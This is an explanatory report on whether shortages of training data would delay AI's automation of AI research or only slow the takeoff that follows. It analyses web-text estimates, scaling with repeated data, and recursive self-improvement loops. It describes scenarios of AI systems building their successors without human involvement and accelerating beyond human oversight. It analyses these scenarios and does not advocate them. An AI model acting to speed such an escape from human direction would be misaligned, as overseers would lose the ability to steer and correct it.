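# Whether a data wall limits takeoff speed or only delays the arrival of human-level AI

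## The question and the terms it uses

AI companies train their models mostly on data that people originally produced, such as web pages, books, computer code, and worked solutions from paid experts. The companies' demand for this data is growing faster than people produce more of it. A data wall is the point at which a lack of suitable new training data reduces the gains from further scaling (larger training runs on more chips).

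The data wall matters to forecasters because many of them expect AI to take over AI research. A system that could do the work of AI researchers could help build a better system, which would do that work better still. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Models need data at every stage of this process, so a shortage could interfere with it at more than one point.

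The claim that "AI will run out of data" is therefore ambiguous. It can be an objection about timelines, meaning that AI will take longer than expected to match human researchers, or about takeoff speed, meaning that progress will be slow after AI has matched them. Suppose that, with unlimited data, AI would match human researchers in 2029 and far surpass them in 2030. If a data shortage delayed these dates to 2034 and 2035, human-level AI would arrive five years late, but takeoff would still last one year. If the shortage delayed only the second date, to 2040, human-level AI would arrive on time, but takeoff would last eleven years, too slow to be called an explosion.

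The two objections need different premises. The timelines objection requires that today's training methods need more or better data to match human researchers than people can write, record or build in a few years. The takeoff objection requires that, even after AI systems are doing research in large numbers, a lack of data they can neither make nor learn to do without would still hold up progress. Evidence that the internet is running short of fresh text supports the timelines objection but is only weakly relevant to the takeoff objection.

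One can consistently accept that a data wall would delay human-level AI and reject the claim that it would limit takeoff speed. For example, Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, argues in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research but are unlikely to stop progress from accelerating afterwards.

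*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, says the two sides disagree far more about when superintelligence will arrive than about whether it will. That is fair, but the arrival date alone doesn't show whether the delay comes before or after AI matches human researchers. Five years of delay before that point and five years of slow progress after it put superintelligence at the same date. In the first case, people spend those years with weaker systems and then face rapid change. In the second, they have those years to observe AI that is already as good at research as they are.

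### How a model uses data

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The developer has the model predict what comes next in an enormous collection of text, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each error. The model predicts text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and developers measure their datasets in tokens too. Training compute is the total calculation that a training run uses. It grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens the model processes, so a company that buys more chips will ordinarily want more text as well.

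The less data a learner needs to acquire a skill, the more sample-efficient it is. Language models have low sample efficiency. According to a footnote in the Forethought essay, today's models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. Transformer gives the example of driving, which a teenager picks up in about 20 hours of practice, while the driverless-car company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more to train its cars. The existing stock of text would be vast for a learner as sample-efficient as a person.

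Developers also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. An RL environment is a task with automatic scoring. For example, the model might have to rebuild an existing piece of software, which is then tested automatically. The model's own attempts supply the training material, so an environment can yield far more data than its builders put into it, but people still have to build it. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which makes environments for several leading AI developers, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise heavily constrains the work. To train models against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in a model's input), he needs expert attackers, who are in limited supply.

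Synthetic data is training data that an AI system produces. A model can write many mathematics problems with solutions, and the developer can keep the ones that pass a check and train the next model on them. This works because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. A computer can do much of the checking in mathematics and programming, but a legal strategy or a choice of research topic is harder to check.

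### Timelines, takeoff and the software loop

Timelines are estimates of how long AI will take to reach a stated level. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), for example, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance at 60 per cent or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capabilities grow after AI reaches the stated level. On his website, Davidson describes it as the time from broadly human-level AI to superintelligent AI. Clark's forecast is about when takeoff starts, and someone who shares it could expect takeoff to last six months or twenty years.

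This report times takeoff from the point where AIs reach parity with humans at AI research. In Davidson's Forethought essay, a company reaches parity when it would make about as much research progress with only its AIs, and no human researchers, as with only its human researchers and no AI developed after 2020. He compares the two over a fixed amount of progress, one year's worth at the 2020–25 rate, because AIs might advance quickly at first and then get stuck. Parity arrives when AIs alone would make that much progress as fast as humans alone would.

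AI at parity need not equal humans at every part of the job. Davidson expects it to be much faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the human staff, but still to need far more data to learn something new. He also expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which little data exists, so that humans and AIs together achieve much more than either would alone. In the notes to the Forethought essay, he guesses that research labour would in effect be ten times larger. If labour accounts for about half of research progress and computing power for the rest, software progress would speed up roughly threefold (the square root of ten) and AI progress overall would speed up twofold. He calls the numbers very rough, but they explain why he dates the start of the explosion from this point.

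Software progress means reaching the same capability with less training compute, through better algorithms or better data. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Because this definition counts better data as software, it is hard to treat data and software as separate inputs.

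The software loop is the cycle in which AI improves AI software, which yields better or more numerous AI researchers, while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Forecasters single it out because each cycle can be quick. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating AI progress produced by this loop alone. Usage varies, and Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

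Whether a fully automated loop speeds up or slows down depends on two opposing effects. A larger AI workforce finds improvements faster, but improvements get harder to find because researchers find the easy ones first. A single number, r (the returns to research effort), summarises the balance. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done on AI software makes the software four times as efficient.

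The threshold value of r is 1. Suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run. When r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, but there are twice as many researchers to do it, so the doublings come at a steady pace. When r is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.4 times as much research as the last, so the doubled workforce finishes it in about 70 per cent of the time. When r is one half, each doubling takes four times as much research as the last, so it takes twice as long even with the doubled workforce.

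Even if r is above 1, progress accelerates only if nothing else limits it. Chan and colleagues list several possible limits, including the computing power for experiments, tasks that are hard to automate, training runs that last for months, and data. Cunningham and colleagues describe such limits in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by one per cent. In their model, better algorithms raise AI capabilities and more capable AI finds better algorithms, and the strength of that loop is the product of the two elasticities. If a lack of good data made each gain in algorithms add less to capabilities, the product would shrink, and an accelerating loop could slow down.

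### Three kinds of shortage, three phases

"Not enough data" can mean a shortage of quantity, quality or coverage, a division Davidson credits to the AI researcher Herbie Bradley. A shortage of quantity is a lack of additional data of the same kind, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty. A shortage of quality is a lack of data that shows the same skills performed better, such as step-by-step expert solutions to hard mathematics problems. A shortage of coverage is a lack of data on skills the dataset does not yet show. Factory work is an obvious example, and the Forethought essay gives a subtler one. A company may have thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one, and more or better spreadsheets would not show how it is done.

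Davidson also splits the future into three phases. In the first, companies keep scaling up until AI reaches parity at AI research. In the second, the software loop drives rapid progress inside data centres, chiefly in AI research. In the third, AI is widely deployed as it learns thousands of particular jobs across the economy. He concedes in a note to the essay that the phases will overlap, and that the last two would blur much more without a software intelligence explosion.

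Wide deployment counts as a separate phase because skill at AI research may not carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities needed to find better algorithms from the broad capabilities on which most economic effects depend. In their account, narrow capabilities could accelerate without broad ones. A shortage of data could therefore slow takeoff in the wider economy without slowing the feedback loop inside the laboratory.

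Crossing the kinds of shortage with the phases gives nine questions. Those in the top row concern timelines, and the rest concern takeoff.

| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to parity at AI research | Is there enough additional text and code of the familiar kinds to make larger training runs worthwhile? | Can developers obtain demonstrations and tasks good enough to teach expert-level research? | Does any dataset show the parts of research that people seldom write down, such as judging which experiment to run? |
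| During the software loop | Does progress on a fixed stock of chips require more data at all? | Where does better data come from once AI outperforms the best human experts? | How does a model master a technique that AI has just invented and no human has explained? |
| In wide deployment | How many examples of each job does a model need? | Are ordinary, messy workplace records good enough to learn from? | Who holds records of work that never reached the internet, and will they share them? |

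### The main positions

Davidson holds that data shortages may well delay parity and will slow the software loop, but will not stop the loop from accelerating or AI from learning most economic work quickly after that. Chan and colleagues hold that data could limit progress much more in some fields than in others, and that AI research is better placed than biology because AI agents can test their ideas quickly. Cunningham and colleagues treat data as one possible bottleneck and leave the matter open, citing some authors who expect it to limit capabilities and others who think most algorithmic progress makes existing data go further.

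These groups overlap. Forethought's author page lists Tom Davidson as the sole author of the data essay, but he also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, and he thanks Alan Chan and Tom Cunningham for comments on the essay. Any agreement among the three publications is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the groups had worked independently.

The sceptics put more weight on skills that nobody has recorded. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026), a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. He disputes the common inference that AI superior in every domain would follow soon after, which is an objection about takeoff. He also told Transformer that data limits how soon AI can master research in the first place, which is largely an objection about timelines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel,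 whom Transformer quotes, suspects that models will need "mind-stretching amounts" of step-by-step expert demonstrations to become competent in each field.

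## How much human-written data is left

Most claims that AI is running out of data go back to one estimate of how much text people have put on the public web. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) compared that stock with the amount of text developers train on and projected both forward to estimate when the two would be equal. The figures here come from the heavily revised 2024 version. They measure the quantity of data, so they bear mainly on when human-level AI arrives.

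### Counting the public web

"Will we run out of data?" starts by estimating the number of pages in Google's index from word frequencies. If a word appears on one page in a thousand in a clean sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Repeating this with 100 words gave a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

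An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes. Combining the central estimates of page count, page size and token size gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each factor, has a median of 510 trillion and a 95 per cent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The paper estimates that Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open training datasets, holds 130 trillion tokens, and that the whole web holds 3,100 trillion, including social media posts and messages that search engines cannot reach.

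Much of this text is useless for training. The authors judged from filtering experiments that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without significantly hurting the model. In one of those experiments, the top 10 per cent gave the best results, and adding the rest seemed to be no better than repeating that tenth.

The last adjustment multiplies the stock by three to five, because a model can usefully read the same text more than once. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies it by four, 510 trillion raw tokens become about 400 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), the summary that accompanied the revised paper, puts the adjusted stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

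The 300 trillion token figure includes repeats, though people often quote it as the amount of good text in existence. Counted once, the text comes to between 60 and 100 trillion tokens.

### When demand would use it up

One projection of demand extends the trend in dataset size across about 80 language models from 2010 to 2024. The training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. If that growth continued, a dataset would pass 300 trillion tokens in 2028. A second projection is based on how much computing power companies are likely to have, and it flattens after about 2030 as chips, electricity and money become harder to find. Giving the two projections equal weight puts the median date for full use of the stock at 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

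Even a large error in the estimated stock of text would move this date by only a few years. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, a stock ten times larger lasts only about 2.6 years longer. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that using all the text on closed platforms and in messaging apps would delay the date by about a year and a half. They also doubted that developers could use much of this text, because of privacy law, lower quality and the number of competing owners. Paying people to write more would not help much. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

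### How much data a given amount of compute needs

Developers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a standard language model, a good approximation is

C = 6ND

where C is compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. For a fixed amount of compute, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter. Setting N = D/20 gives C = 0.3D², so the data requirement grows with the square root of compute. A company with 100 times more compute should use 10 times more data, on a model 10 times larger.

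With D at 300 trillion tokens, C is 0.3 × (3 × 10¹⁴)², or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Villalobos and colleagues give a higher figure, 5 × 10²⁸, because they project that the stock will have grown to about 400 trillion tokens by the time demand catches up with it. With that stock, C is 0.3 × (4 × 10¹⁴)², or 4.8 × 10²⁸.

Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the forecast, keeps a table of training datasets up to August 2025. The largest compute estimate in it is 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. A training run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 500 times larger. The real gap is probably smaller, because the table omits the recent flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

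The formula also assumes that developers want the best model they can train with their compute. In practice they often overtrain, using more than the optimal 20 tokens per parameter. For the same training compute, an overtrained model is smaller and therefore cheaper to run, but it needs more text. At Behemoth's level of compute, the optimal dataset would have been about 13 trillion tokens. Meta used 30 trillion, or roughly 100 tokens per parameter, five times the optimal ratio.

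A company that used 100 times Behemoth's compute, or 5.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and kept to 100 tokens per parameter would need 300 trillion tokens, the entire stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that with fivefold overtraining, the stock would run out at a similar amount of compute (6 × 10²⁷ FLOP), in 2027 instead of 2028. With hundredfold overtraining, which they thought might be most profitable under some assumptions about demand, it would have run out in 2025.

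### How far repetition stretches the stock

The factor of three to five for repetition is based on experiments first reported in 2023. The journal version, Muennighoff and Rush (2025), covers 400 training runs, some with repeated text. For a given amount of compute, up to four passes over the same text gave almost the same loss (a model's average error in predicting text) as fresh text. Later passes helped less and less, until extra compute brought no improvement. Extrapolating from these runs suggests that repetition could stretch a dataset by as much as 15 times, but Villalobos and colleagues capped the factor at five because the last gains would take so many inefficient passes.

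*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of repetition more directly, by training small models on repeated and fresh text and working out how much fresh text would have produced the same result as the repeats. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of a fresh token after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

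These numbers fit the older adjustment well. Five passes over a dataset add four repeats, and if each repeat is worth half as much as new text, the dataset counts as three times its size. With ten passes at the same average value, it counts as 5.5 times its size. Repetition can therefore replace missing text, but training still takes the compute of five or ten datasets, so compute grows faster than the effective size of the data.

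Researchers have had to revise their estimates of what happens when a model trains on the same text many times. In the simplest older formula, each pass through the text is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction were three quarters, endless repetition would be worth four times the original text, and the loss would level off there. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that too much repetition made the loss rise instead. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), each additional pass did more damage than the last, and the damage grew fastest for large models on small datasets.

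There can therefore be a best possible model for a given amount of text. In Chai and Xiong's fit, the best model for half a billion unique tokens has 164 million parameters and is trained for 5.3 passes over them. Within the range they tested, using more compute on that text in any way made the predicted result worse. Larger models also overfit sooner. With the text held fixed, the best number of passes dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

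It is unclear how far this applies to frontier models, which are far larger but are also trained on far more text. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of unique text along with the size of the model, the best number of passes barely changed. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) supports this with a mathematical argument about a much simpler kind of model. The danger is that companies run out of new text but keep enlarging their models. In the experiments, models tolerated less repetition as they grew if the amount of unique text did not grow too.

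### Dataset sizes since the forecast

Enough time has passed to test the forecast. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in April 2024. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest datasets should have reached 36 trillion tokens by April 2025 and 86 trillion by April 2026. The first prediction was correct. Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI lists its training dataset at 36 trillion tokens.

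The second looks wrong, at least for models whose developers publish the number of training tokens. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, and the news site The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger one. Microsoft AI (2026) used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1. Smaller developers used less, as the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and *Motif 3* (2026) show.

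| Model | Released | Training tokens (trillions) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 | Epoch AI |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (preview) | April 2025 | 30 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3 235B | April 2025 | 36 | Epoch AI |
| Trinity Large | early 2026 | 17 | *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2026 | 33 | The Decoder |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 | Microsoft AI |
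| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | *Motif 3* |

Epoch AI's table also lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from August 2025, which would be half the stock. But it lists 23 trillion for a smaller version released the same day, and without an explanation for the difference, the larger number deserves little weight. A bigger problem is that the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their dataset sizes secret, and they may well have trained on more data than the known figures show.

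The plateau may have occurred because the easily available text ran out. If filtering keeps 10 to 40 per cent of Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens, 13 to 52 trillion remain, so a dataset of 30 trillion could already contain much of the good text in the archive that most developers start from. Alternatively, companies may have had plenty of text left but found better uses for their compute, such as reinforcement learning. We can't tell which explanation is right from dataset sizes alone. If growth resumed at the old rate from 33 trillion tokens in 2026, a dataset would reach 300 trillion after about two and a half years, well inside the forecast interval. No model with a reliable published figure has matched the scenario in which hundredfold overtraining uses up the stock by 2025.

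The published totals also overstate how much human writing the models were trained on. VentureBeat reports that Arcee, the American company behind Trinity Large, used over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, nearly half of the total. Microsoft AI, by contrast, trained only on human-made material and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its data. DeepSeek filtered out mass-produced and templated web text. As AI-written pages spread, the web's growth will become a less and less reliable measure of growth in human text.

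Restrictions on access could also shrink the stock. Villalobos and colleagues counted the text that Google can find, whether or not its owners would let a company train on it. Copyright covers much of the web, and rights holders have used takedown notices against training datasets such as the Pile. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection built to avoid this problem, with 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. At 4 bytes per token, that is about 2 trillion tokens, a fifteenth of what Microsoft AI used. The collection doesn't include everything with an open licence, but it suggests how much text developers would lose if they could use only such sources. So far they have not been limited in this way. About 70 per cent of Motif 3's training data, for example, came from a collection that the chipmaker NVIDIA has made public.

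### Why the wall is gradual

Using up the stock would not stop progress on the day it happened. Researchers often approximate a model's loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which E is the error that no model could avoid, and A, B, α and β are positive constants fitted to experiments. The second term shrinks as the model gets larger and the third shrinks as the data grows. If D is stuck, a company can still reduce the second term by building a larger model. Each increase in size then removes a smaller slice of the error, until almost all of what remains is due to the lack of data.

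Villalobos and colleagues estimated that with a dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, larger models could still deliver gains equivalent to about 100 times more compute with ample data before progress levelled off. This may be too optimistic. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on small datasets and found that a shortage of text hurt large models more than small ones, whereas the formula above applies the same penalty at every size. If the pattern holds at the frontier, enlarging the model will stop helping sooner. That is a big extrapolation, though, because their datasets were about a million times smaller than the one in the forecast.

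When the data wall arrives also depends on how well developers can use existing text. In 2022 Villalobos and colleagues expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later moved the date to 2028, mostly because of two discoveries. Carefully filtered web pages proved to be better training data than curated collections of books and papers, which made the stock of high-quality text five times larger. Training on the same text for a few passes proved nearly harmless, which effectively increased the stock another two to five times.

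### What a count of public text leaves out

Token counts are a poor guide to quality. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that quality has no standard measure, so they call one dataset better than another if it produces a better model at a similar size. Their filter separates useful pages from junk, but it does not show how many of the useful pages contain expert work, or whether a model trained on all of them could do research at the level of a good scientist.

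The value of a repeated token also depends on the data. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers a later stage of training, in which models learn to imitate long written-out solutions to problems. It found that, with equal compute, several passes over a small set of solutions could work better than one pass over a larger set. A developer at that stage may gain more from a modest number of excellent examples than from another trillion tokens of web text.

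The token count is even less informative about coverage. Villalobos and colleagues note that the right data depends on the skills a developer wants, and that looking for the datasets behind valuable skills could reveal gaps their totals do not show. If people kept publishing the same kinds of material, a web ten times the size would still have proportionally few records of how researchers chose an experiment or why they gave up on an idea. A company could also fill an important gap with a dataset too small to affect the 300 trillion token estimate.

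## Whether data runs short before AI research is automated

Even unlimited web text might not let a company automate its research, because very little of it shows how researchers decide what to do. The timelines objection is mostly about this gap. Its proponents argue that AI needs training data on the main skills of AI research to match human researchers, but that hardly any data exists for some of those skills and companies cannot produce it quickly. They conclude that AI will match human researchers later than recent progress suggests.

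Davidson accepts that a shortage of data may delay the automation of AI research, although he rejects the objection that it would limit the takeoff that follows. In the Forethought essay, he says that limits on the quantity and quality of data are already somewhat reducing the gains from scaling up pretraining. He adds that code is abundant, but that much less data demonstrates research taste, a sense of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. He thinks the length of any delay depends on how well skills learned through RL carry over to new tasks and, if they carry over badly, on how hard it is to gather data specialised to AI research. He covers this phase only briefly and does not support his judgement with a detailed argument.

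### How much research data automation needs

AI research consists of very different tasks. Epoch AI has proposed a catalogue of them, modelled on O*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. The proposal's examples include writing the code for an experiment and deciding which experiment to run next.

The lack of data on choosing experiments matters less if skill at coding carries over to choosing them. Davidson thinks this kind of generalisation from RL has been fairly limited so far. If it stays limited, he thinks developers may have to construct data for most parts of the research workflow. They could record researchers' screens or build RL environments for one research task after another.

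Nathan Lambert, who trains openly published language models, took a similar view in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He thought that RL worked in domains already covered in pretraining, and that using it to teach entirely unfamiliar problems was a new area of research. But when his team trained a model called Tülu 3, a small synthetic dataset for following instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Lambert called this a lucky find, and his team could not plan on skills carrying over in this way. He wrote when large-scale RL was new, so his remarks are weak evidence about how today's training generalises.

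AI might also reach parity while remaining worse than people at some parts of the job, because parity compares total research progress. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do AI research that would take a person one working day. That works out to 20 million researcher-days every day. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction and assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. A workforce of that size could partly make up for weak judgement by trying many poor ideas for each good one.

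Trying ideas takes chips as well as labour, though. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear whether small experiments show what will work in the largest training runs. If they do, a company can replace much of the missing judgement with trial and error. If only large experiments are informative, the company can run only a few and has to choose them well, so a lack of data on research judgement would delay parity much more.

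### Skills that nobody has written down

Tom Reed thinks the gaps in the data are wide. The Transformer article that presents his case lists many skills that AI research requires, from writing clean code and designing experiments to coordinating dozens of projects, running enormous computer clusters and producing the chips inside them. People learn these skills through experience, and much of what they know is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't write it down. Some of the other necessary knowledge depends on studies that nobody has run. On this argument, even a far more sample-efficient model couldn't learn what it needed, because the data wouldn't exist.

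Several of these examples are irrelevant to whether AIs can match human AI researchers. Researchers at an AI company do not manufacture chips, so AIs could match them without knowing how to make chips. Human researchers also do not have the results of studies that nobody has run, so AIs would not need those results to match them. The argument is much stronger for research taste, experimental design and coordinating many projects, because human researchers have these skills and models may not.

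Lambert wrote that machine-learning research relies on "poking around the data, building intuitions" and launching expensive training runs on a hunch. He expected models trained on narrow scores to get better at improving those scores, but not to have the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3, OpenAI's breakthrough model of 2020.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that forecasts of a fast takeoff already allow for this. The scenario *AI 2027* assumed that people working without AI help would need about five years to get from an AI that can do all the coding to one that can do all the research. It forecast that the coding AI would speed up this work about fivefold. Greenblatt guessed threefold, which would shorten the five years to 20 months.

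That calculation assumes that AI coders speed up whatever work remains. They could write experiment code faster, but they would help much less if the remaining work is waiting for human researchers to make decisions and see how they turn out. The data objection is therefore a reason to expect the step from coder to researcher to take longer than these forecasts suggest, even if they are right about the size of the step.

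A model might still learn a tacit skill from the results of using it, even if nobody has written the skill down. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking. Published papers usually state which of several methods worked best, so a model can learn by comparing ideas with outcomes. These predictions are an incomplete test of research taste, however, because choosing between ideas that someone else has proposed is easier than coming up with a good one, and failed ideas often go unpublished.

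AI companies also have records that outsiders never see. Chan and colleagues say the companies have unmatched data on their own workflows. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* (2025), Davidson similarly noted that the laboratories building the models also produce the relevant data, chiefly examples of people doing AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), Anthropic recently examined Slack messages and other internal documents to measure how much of its research AI performs. If those records are detailed enough to show who did which part of a project, they probably also contain some of the reasons for choosing one experiment over another.

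Automation adds to these records. Mint reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out multi-step work) were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Whenever a researcher gives an agent a task, rejects its plan or corrects its result, the exchange leaves a written record of the researcher's judgement, which the company could use to train later models. Even if researchers don't type out their reasons, a large collection of these judgements would still be useful.

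Records of the rarest decisions are bound to be thin. Davidson told Transformer in 2025 that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations might number only in the double digits. Reed expects automated researchers to be especially poor at inventing new paradigms, meaning major changes in how models learn. So few paradigm changes have happened that a complete record of them would still be a small dataset. However, AIs might reach parity without this skill. They only have to match one year's worth of progress at the 2020–25 rate, and many small improvements might add up to that.

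### How quickly companies could collect the data

Reed uses TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, to illustrate the problem of collecting data. He imagines every employee wearing a camera, narrating the job and helping the AI whenever it runs into trouble. He suspects that developers would need months of recordings to begin, that the first round of training would not work, and that they would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. He thinks such problems would drag out takeoff for several years. Before parity, the same problems would slow an attempt to record AI researchers.

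Collecting data should be much easier in an AI company than in a chip factory. Chan and colleagues point out that AI research is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and takes place inside the companies that want to automate it. Researchers already do most of their work on computers the company controls. They would also work out how to train on recordings of that work, so they could quickly change what they record after a failed attempt. Several years looks too long for this setting, although Reed is probably right that the first attempt would fail.

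The amount of data a model would need is harder to estimate. Recording a thousand researchers for a year would provide a thousand person-years of work, which is 200 times as much experience as a person needs if it takes five years to become a competent researcher. Today's models use at least 100,000 times as much text as people do, so 200 times as much experience might be far too little. But a trained model already knows a lot about AI research from papers and code, and might need only a little more data to become good at it. Collection could take months or many years depending on how much data is needed, and no public experiment seems to have measured this.

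Raw recordings of experts at work may also be unsuitable, because according to Transformer they are probably too unstructured for current training methods. Someone has to turn them into tasks with scores, and Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs warns that developers who rush this will "just produce slop", though he thinks this could eventually change. McIntyre has to hire scarce security experts from outside, whereas an AI company already employs the experts it needs for AI research. But building these tasks takes them away from their research, so the company has to accept slower progress now in return for faster automation later.

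The most important decisions in AI research can be the hardest to score. A computer can check within minutes whether new code runs faster, but a decision about how to train a flagship model may take months to prove right or wrong. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more. RL needs many scored attempts, so a three-month run can't serve as an ordinary training task. Lambert accepted that some parts of model training, such as lowering a model's error, are easy to verify, but he did not think these parts were holding progress back. Developers can substitute small experiments for large ones if the small ones predict the results of the large ones well enough.

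Companies can afford to spend far more on data than they do now. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions for computing power. Some people guess that around 20 per cent of computing power is used to generate data. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way", which is plausible when the obstacle is the price of an expert's time. Money helps less when only a few people have the necessary skill, or when nobody can know whether a decision was good until a long experiment ends.

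### What has happened since 2024

The data wall was already a familiar worry in 2024. That year, in his influential essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that AI would soon automate AI research, but named the data wall as an important source of uncertainty. He warned that training ever larger models on scraped text could soon run into serious limits, though he expected developers to overcome them, likely with methods such as synthetic data and RL.

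Progress since then has mostly matched that expectation. In the Forethought essay, Davidson says that the shortage of good internet data slowed progress in 2025, but that new techniques such as RL kept up the overall pace. Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on synthetic data and on feedback that a computer can verify. Developers therefore got around the shortage in the fields where answers are easiest to check, but doing the same for research judgement is harder.

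Coding also advanced faster than some specialists expected. In 2025 Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training data for automating software engineering, told Transformer that AI was very far from doing even fairly simple software tasks by itself. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. Erdil's mistake about coding does not refute the timelines objection, because code is plentiful and computers can test it. Someone who thought data was the limiting input would therefore expect AI to master coding early.

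A measure of whole research projects would be more informative, and Anthropic has tried to build one, the R&D Automation Index, using a scale that Epoch AI developed. At AL0, AI plays no part in the work. At AL3, it "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. At AL5, it works without any human involvement. Mint reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, led under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. It collaborated or led in more than 90 per cent of the work, and worked fully autonomously in none of it.

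The rise is striking, but Anthropic took the measurement itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) notes the company's own warnings that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The index is also a poor guide to how much human work is left, because even when Claude leads a task, a person has decided that the task is worth doing. The index could rise a long way if AI took over all the execution, even if people kept choosing the projects, which is the most important skill.

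OpenAI similarly said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the company as "making strong progress" towards it. The researcher would differ from the intern mainly in its judgement, and data for training that judgement is scarce.

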